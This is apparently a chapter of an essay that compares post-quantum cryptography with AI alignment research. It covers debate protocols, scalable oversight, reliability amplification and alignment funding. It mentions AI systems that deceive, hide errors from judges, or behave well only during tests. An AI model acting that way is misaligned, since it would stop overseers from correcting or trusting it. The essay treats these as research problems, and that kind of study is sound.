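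The agencies did not name the affected systems. The next day NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that this statement seems to cover only the published lattice work, and he collects outside guesses about the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's advice that the discovery may be a classical attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that someone had broken P-256, the most common of these curves, though cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that may be far from practical. As of 4 December nobody had confirmed either account.

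If the guesses are right, the new standards are needed first against AI-assisted mathematics on ordinary computers, and z in Mosca's inequality was much smaller than qubit counts would have suggested. The work would still have been useful, because it produced replacements that do not depend on factoring or discrete logarithms. Hybrids that pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve would lose some of their value, since their security would depend on ML-KEM alone.

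Changing cryptography too quickly is also risky. Ryan thinks users of the lattice standards are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through Anthropic's published attack. Soghoian fears that hurrying to upgrade everything at once could cause outages.

### Why it could be done without the machine

Post-quantum cryptographers depended less on hardware than almost anyone else in quantum information science. They knew from Shor's algorithm and the circuit model what a quantum attacker could do, and NIST turned this into a specification. They could also abandon the mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm solves and look for others, whereas the builders of quantum computers had to deal with whatever noise their devices produced.

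Testing was cheap and the results were hard to dispute. When Beullens produced Rainbow's secret key, nobody argued about whether Rainbow had failed, whereas the argument over D-Wave's speedups lasted years. The designers did not have to pay people to attack their schemes, because breaking a well-known candidate makes a cryptographer's reputation. Without NIST, the field might have ended up with dozens of respectable schemes and no agreement on which to install. NIST's choice gave browser makers and government buyers something to agree on.

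The testing was much better at finding classical weaknesses than quantum ones. Researchers could run an attack on SIKE, but a quantum attack remains theoretical until someone builds a computer that can run it, and fewer people know how to look for quantum attacks. Structured lattices had years of public review before an AI system found the attack of November 2026.

Nobody has proved that any of the standards is secure. A proof that either learning with errors or the decoding problem behind HQC is hard would also prove that P and NP are different. SLH-DSA has the most conservative basis, since it needs only a good hash function, but it can only sign. No method for agreeing on a key has an equally conservative basis, and an eavesdropper who records traffic now could read it later by breaking the key exchange. The new standards cannot protect messages that eavesdroppers have already stored under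 RSA or elliptic curves.

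## The comparison with AI safety research

Post-quantum cryptographers developed defences against a machine that nobody had built. Some AI safety researchers hope to prepare in the same way for AI systems far more capable than today's. Much of their theoretical work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend, even when it is better at the task than the people checking its work. The history of quantum computing looks like evidence that such research can succeed before the systems exist.

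Few people seem to have made this comparison in any detail. The main exception is Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

### Aaronson's comparison

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson said that scientists need either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress. He cited quantum computing as a field that had progressed through theory. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had instead progressed with huge amounts of data and almost no theory to explain its success. For decades, alignment had neither experiments nor a rigorous theory, so nothing outside the researchers' own heads could show them that they were wrong, and they risked working on whatever the field's leaders thought was important.

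Aaronson had followed the debate about AI risk since about 2006 but had stayed out of it. He changed his mind partly because language models such as GPT-3 made experiments possible, and partly because Paul Christiano and others had begun to develop a theory. Christiano had been Aaronson's student at MIT and earned a doctorate in quantum computing under Umesh Vazirani before moving to AI safety. In *OpenAI!*, which announced his own move, Aaronson compared the new theory to quantum computing theory in 1992, still "ridiculously primitive" but with plenty of room to grow.

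By 1995, three years after that date, quantum computing had Shor's algorithm and an error-correcting code. Alignment theory did not make comparable progress over a similar period. In an October 2025 talk to the UK's AI Security Institute, written up in *Archive for December, 2025*, Aaronson (2025) described recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. He still had no systematic answer to what theorists could contribute, only a collection of separate problems. It would be unfair to treat a remark in a blog post as a timetable, but he had clearly hoped for more progress.

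### What the history supports

Theorists proved results about quantum computers in the 1980s and 1990s that still apply to the machines of 2026. The threshold theorem turned an apparently fatal objection into a target for engineers. Government agencies began paying for the work when a useful machine was decades away. Together, these facts show that research on an unbuilt technology need not be wasted. Aaronson once doubted this for AI alignment, because he thought people knew so little about future superintelligent AI that anything they did about it would probably be useless or harmful.

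However, quantum information science is only one field, and people cite it because it went well. Aaronson's own example of a field with neither clear theory nor relevant experiments is string theory, which researchers have struggled for decades to connect with evidence. Quantum researchers have also been unusually keen to record their own history. Crease reports Glickman's warning that this enthusiasm can hide dead ends and encourage exaggerated claims.

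### No agreed model of the machine

The most important difference is that by 1993 quantum theorists had an exact definition of a quantum computer that did not depend on the hardware. AI researchers have no such definition of a future AI system, or of what it would mean for one to be safe. Aaronson suggests that turning "this AI will be nice" into mathematics may be 90 per cent of the problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000, spent much of the 2010s looking for the missing definitions. Its researchers studied idealised agents, asking, for example, how an agent should reason about facts it has no time to work out and when it should trust a more capable successor it has designed.

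Their best-known result, from 2016, is logical induction. Suppose an agent has to estimate the chance that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. Standard probability theory assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the answer would have to be 0 or 1. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues instead treated probabilities as market prices, where a ticket on a statement pays a dollar if it turns out to be true. Their algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They proved that the prices of provable statements approach a dollar. Until the agent can calculate a digit, it learns to give each possibility about 10 per cent, provided that the digits have no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit.

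This advanced the theory of rational belief, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody has shown that a neural network trained on text reasons in a similar way. Yao's 1993 theorem let quantum theorists carry results from one model of a quantum computer to another, while MIRI had nothing similar to connect its agents to the AI systems that companies later built.

In 2018 MIRI shifted much of its effort to new research that it mostly kept private, and two years later it said this work had gone worse than it had hoped. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and calls for aggressive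 government action to prevent it.

MIRI was small, so its failure does not show that a larger effort would also have failed. Quantum theorists also had no important application for their model between 1985 and 1994. But MIRI is the closest thing AI safety has to a direct test of the comparison, because capable people worked on theory years before the machine existed, and little of their theory applied to it when it came.

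Even with an exact definition of safety, checking a system against it could be very hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a simple neural network always satisfies a given alignment property is NP-hard. For systems that can run any program, no algorithm can decide this in every case. Like Kitaev's theorem about lowest-energy states, these results cover the worst case, and a system designed to be checked might be much easier to check.

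Aaronson advises a field without a theory to break off a piece small enough to have one. Christiano attempts this with his no-coincidence conjecture. In a simple example, a neural network takes 20 bits and returns ten numbers, and ten negative numbers represent a catastrophe. If the network's weights are random, each number is negative about half the time, so about one input in 1,024 gives ten negatives. With roughly a million possible inputs, about a thousand should be catastrophic. Having none would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in the network's structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that in such cases, some short piece of evidence lets an efficient algorithm determine, with high confidence, that the network is not just random.

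If he is right, researchers might be able to rule out a rare disaster without testing every input. Aaronson is sceptical because he thinks the explanation could be hopelessly obscure. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at Texas, have so far worked out for which kinds of random network the question makes sense. Their work is useful preparation, but it is still far from a guarantee about a language model.

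### Debate

Complexity theory has had its greatest influence on AI safety through debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because a liar's opponent could find the lie and explain it.

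Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. The judge asks each for its intermediate result halfway through. If the results match, the dispute is about the second half; otherwise, it is about the first. After 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way. If the judge hears only one argument from a single system, it can settle only NP questions. They also ran a small experiment in which a program acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

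One problem is that the judge is human. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) points out that interactive proofs work on mathematically precise problems, and that Shamir's theorem about PSPACE fails if the checker has to consult human judgement as a black box. Shamir's proof turns the problem into algebra, which can't be done with a person's opinion. Having two competing systems avoids this difficulty because the judge needs an opinion only on the step in dispute, but the question must still break down into steps a person can judge.

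The original theorem gave the honest debater unlimited computing power. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many. If the person's judgements are consistent, the number of judgements needed stays fixed however long the task is. If the judgements vary at random, the protocols require that the overall answer not be too sensitive to small changes in them.

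The second weakness is that a dishonest debater can hide a mistake in an argument so complicated that neither side can find it. In 2025 the three proposed that one system break a claim into parts and the other estimate the probability that each part is true. The second system can then rate the argument as doubtful without pinpointing the mistake. They proved this works if the answer is stable, meaning that tiny changes in those probabilities barely change it.

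Many real arguments are not stable. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps, each 99.99 per cent certain, it is about 90 per cent likely to be right. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure falls to 37 per cent. A judge would have to distinguish 99.99 per cent confidence from 99.9 per cent at each step.

These theorems also describe the behavior of perfect debaters, which training may not produce. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that before relying on the method, a company would also have to show that training brings the system's error rate below some limit, that continued training keeps it there, and that errors at that rate cannot cause a disaster. The last condition restricts the argument to uses where a few mistakes are acceptable. The paper's example is an AI system doing research inside a company.

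*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones in simplified games. It measures general ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, the weaker one succeeded an estimated 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and 9.4 per cent in a wargame. Even in debate, the supervisor failed almost half the time, which is far too often for a safety case. The experiments covered only a single step of supervision.

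### The search for a threshold theorem

A threshold theorem for alignment would show that imperfect AI systems can supervise one another reliably, as long as each is good enough to begin with. In 2016 Christiano described something close to this, which he called reliability amplification. He wanted to build a capable system out of many weaker agents, but errors accumulate when agents are combined this way. If a decision depends on ten agents and each has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the decision has nearly a 10 per cent chance of going badly wrong.

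His remedy resembles the three-qubit code. Three agents discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and they vote. Two of the three go wrong together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. When just one goes wrong, the result depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal.

| How often a single bad agent gets its way | Failure rate of the group |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.03% |
| One time in ten | 0.32% |
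| One time in three, as in a random choice | 1.0% |

The first row is the only one where voting roughly squares the error rate, as quantum error correction does. In the second row, each round of voting cuts the error rate by about a factor of three, so it takes two rounds to offset the increase from combining ten agents. Voting also uses time that the agents could have spent on the problem. In the third row, voting does not reduce the error rate.

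The table assumes that the agents fail independently, which is the assumption Gil Kalai disputed for qubits. There is much better reason to doubt it for AI systems, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy gets a question wrong, all three may give the same wrong answer, and a vote would then make that answer look more trustworthy.

*Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) explains that some versions of the threshold theorem hold even when an adversary chooses what happens at every faulty location, as long as the location or strength of the faults is still limited. An AI system that has gone wrong may not stay within such limits. It may be cleverer than the agents outvoting it, and it can argue with them.

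Quantum engineers can also measure directly whether error correction is working. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have no such measurement. They rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty and probes of a model's internal workings. If several of these share a flaw, researchers who treat them as independent will be too confident in the overall result.

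In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not find any single set-up in which all the parts of Christiano's larger scheme worked together, because the answer to one objection seemed to make another worse. A commenter on *The control problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that researchers with backgrounds in physics and mathematics are too quick to assume that error correction will keep AI aligned. One physicist had apparently insisted that "super good error correction code" would solve everything.

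Physicists proved the quantum threshold theorem after they had defined what an error was and described how errors spread. Alignment researchers are still working on both steps, though nobody has proved that a similar threshold for alignment cannot exist.

### The threat and the customers

Shor's algorithm gave governments one specific reason to care about quantum computers and cryptographers one specific attack to defend against. AI has no single equivalent. Aaronson describes one group of researchers who worry mostly about biased or misused systems and another who worry about superintelligence killing everyone, and says the two despise each other. A method that stops a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions may do nothing about a system that behaves well only during tests.

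The mission agencies that funded quantum computing in the 1990s are also a poor precedent for AI safety funders. Those agencies wanted a quantum computer, and most of their money went towards building one. AI companies already have customers and investors to pay for more capable systems. Post-quantum cryptography is the better comparison, because its funders were paying for protection against quantum computers.

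Safety and capability can also be hard to separate. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn the models into popular products. Error correction similarly makes a quantum computer more reliable and therefore better at breaking codes.

### Less time, more experiments

Experimenters took about 28 years to get from the threshold theorem to Google's test below the threshold. That gave theorists time to find better codes and cryptographers time to discard Rainbow and SIKE. An AI safety programme that needs ten years, by contrast, may find that its subject has changed several times before it finishes. Aaronson joined OpenAI in June 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. To prepare *Transcript*, the text of an August 2026 debate on alignment between Yudkowsky and Irving, gustaf (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to merge the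 drafts and its successor, Fable 5.2, to write the subheadings.

The same speed has let alignment researchers run experiments they once could not. They can train a model to deceive, look inside it and test whether a safeguard works, whereas quantum theorists in 1996 had no machine on which to try error correction. Aaronson told Filan in 2023 that GPT could deceive about as well as a preschooler, and that he expected this ability to improve gradually, giving researchers a chance to respond at each stage. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the situation sounded hopeless if AI instead jumped straight to a superhuman system plotting in secret.

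By 2025 he was more worried about methods that work in today's experiments but fail on much more capable systems. The magnetic resonance experiments on a few qubits had a similar limitation.

### Who pays for alignment theory

Governments have begun to fund alignment research directly. The largest public programme devoted to it by name is probably the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It launched in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

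That announcement promised a second round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. First-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing time, which quantum information theorists had little need for in 1995.

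The project mainly funds research aimed at understanding, in fields from complexity theory to cognitive science. The UK government also gave commercial reasons for supporting it, saying at the launch that solving alignment would remove a barrier to the use of AI and maintain Britain's competitive edge. This resembles the argument about national power that Glickman found behind quantum funding.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on AI assurance through its Safeguarded AI programme, which it announced with a budget of £59 million. The original plan was for an AI system to prove, within a mathematical model of the world, that its proposed actions would meet a safety specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on category theory, formal verification and how people would use such tools. In December 2026, ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still listed the programme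 as open. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses, so for open-ended tasks the programme lacks the same definitions that MIRI lacked.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with help from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The first awards totalled $10.9 million and funded research on both understanding and assurance. DARPA's AI Quantified programme, begun in 2024, aims for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. This is assurance for a military customer, who needs to know both whether a system is safe and whether it will work. In July 2025 the White House called for DARPA to lead further work on interpreting and controlling AI systems, together with the NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

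That centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, mostly tests models and develops standards. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill authorising $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

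| Programme | Amount | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | Understanding |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59 million announced | Assurance |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million in first awards | Understanding and assurance |
| US standards centre | Up to $10 million in 2026 | Assurance |

None of these programmes aims mainly to make AI more capable, which sets them apart from the quantum calls of the 1990s. They are also small. The US government spends about $1 billion a year on quantum information science, roughly 100 times the standards centre's budget, although other agencies fund AI safety too.

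A private foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has now committed more than any of them. In June 2026 researchers from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, joined others to form the nonprofit Resolution, with Irving as chief scientist. Coefficient Giving gave it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and also supports Aaronson's group in Texas, so alignment theory depends on one donor at least as heavily as Waterloo's institutes once did on Lazaridis.

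Resolution is betting that theory will make it easier to hand research to AI systems, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which directions to pursue. Proofs are also easier to check than most experimental claims. Another new nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), wants to find safety methods comparable to the basic building blocks of cryptography. Its founders include cryptographers, and it plans to publish impossibility results as well as designs.

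At the August debate, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed. But Irving does not promise a complete proof of safety. In an interview with Reed, he said it would be useful to show that one family of methods works and another faces a fundamental obstacle, so that companies know which to abandon. He thinks a sufficiently clear obstacle could also justify slowing AI development.
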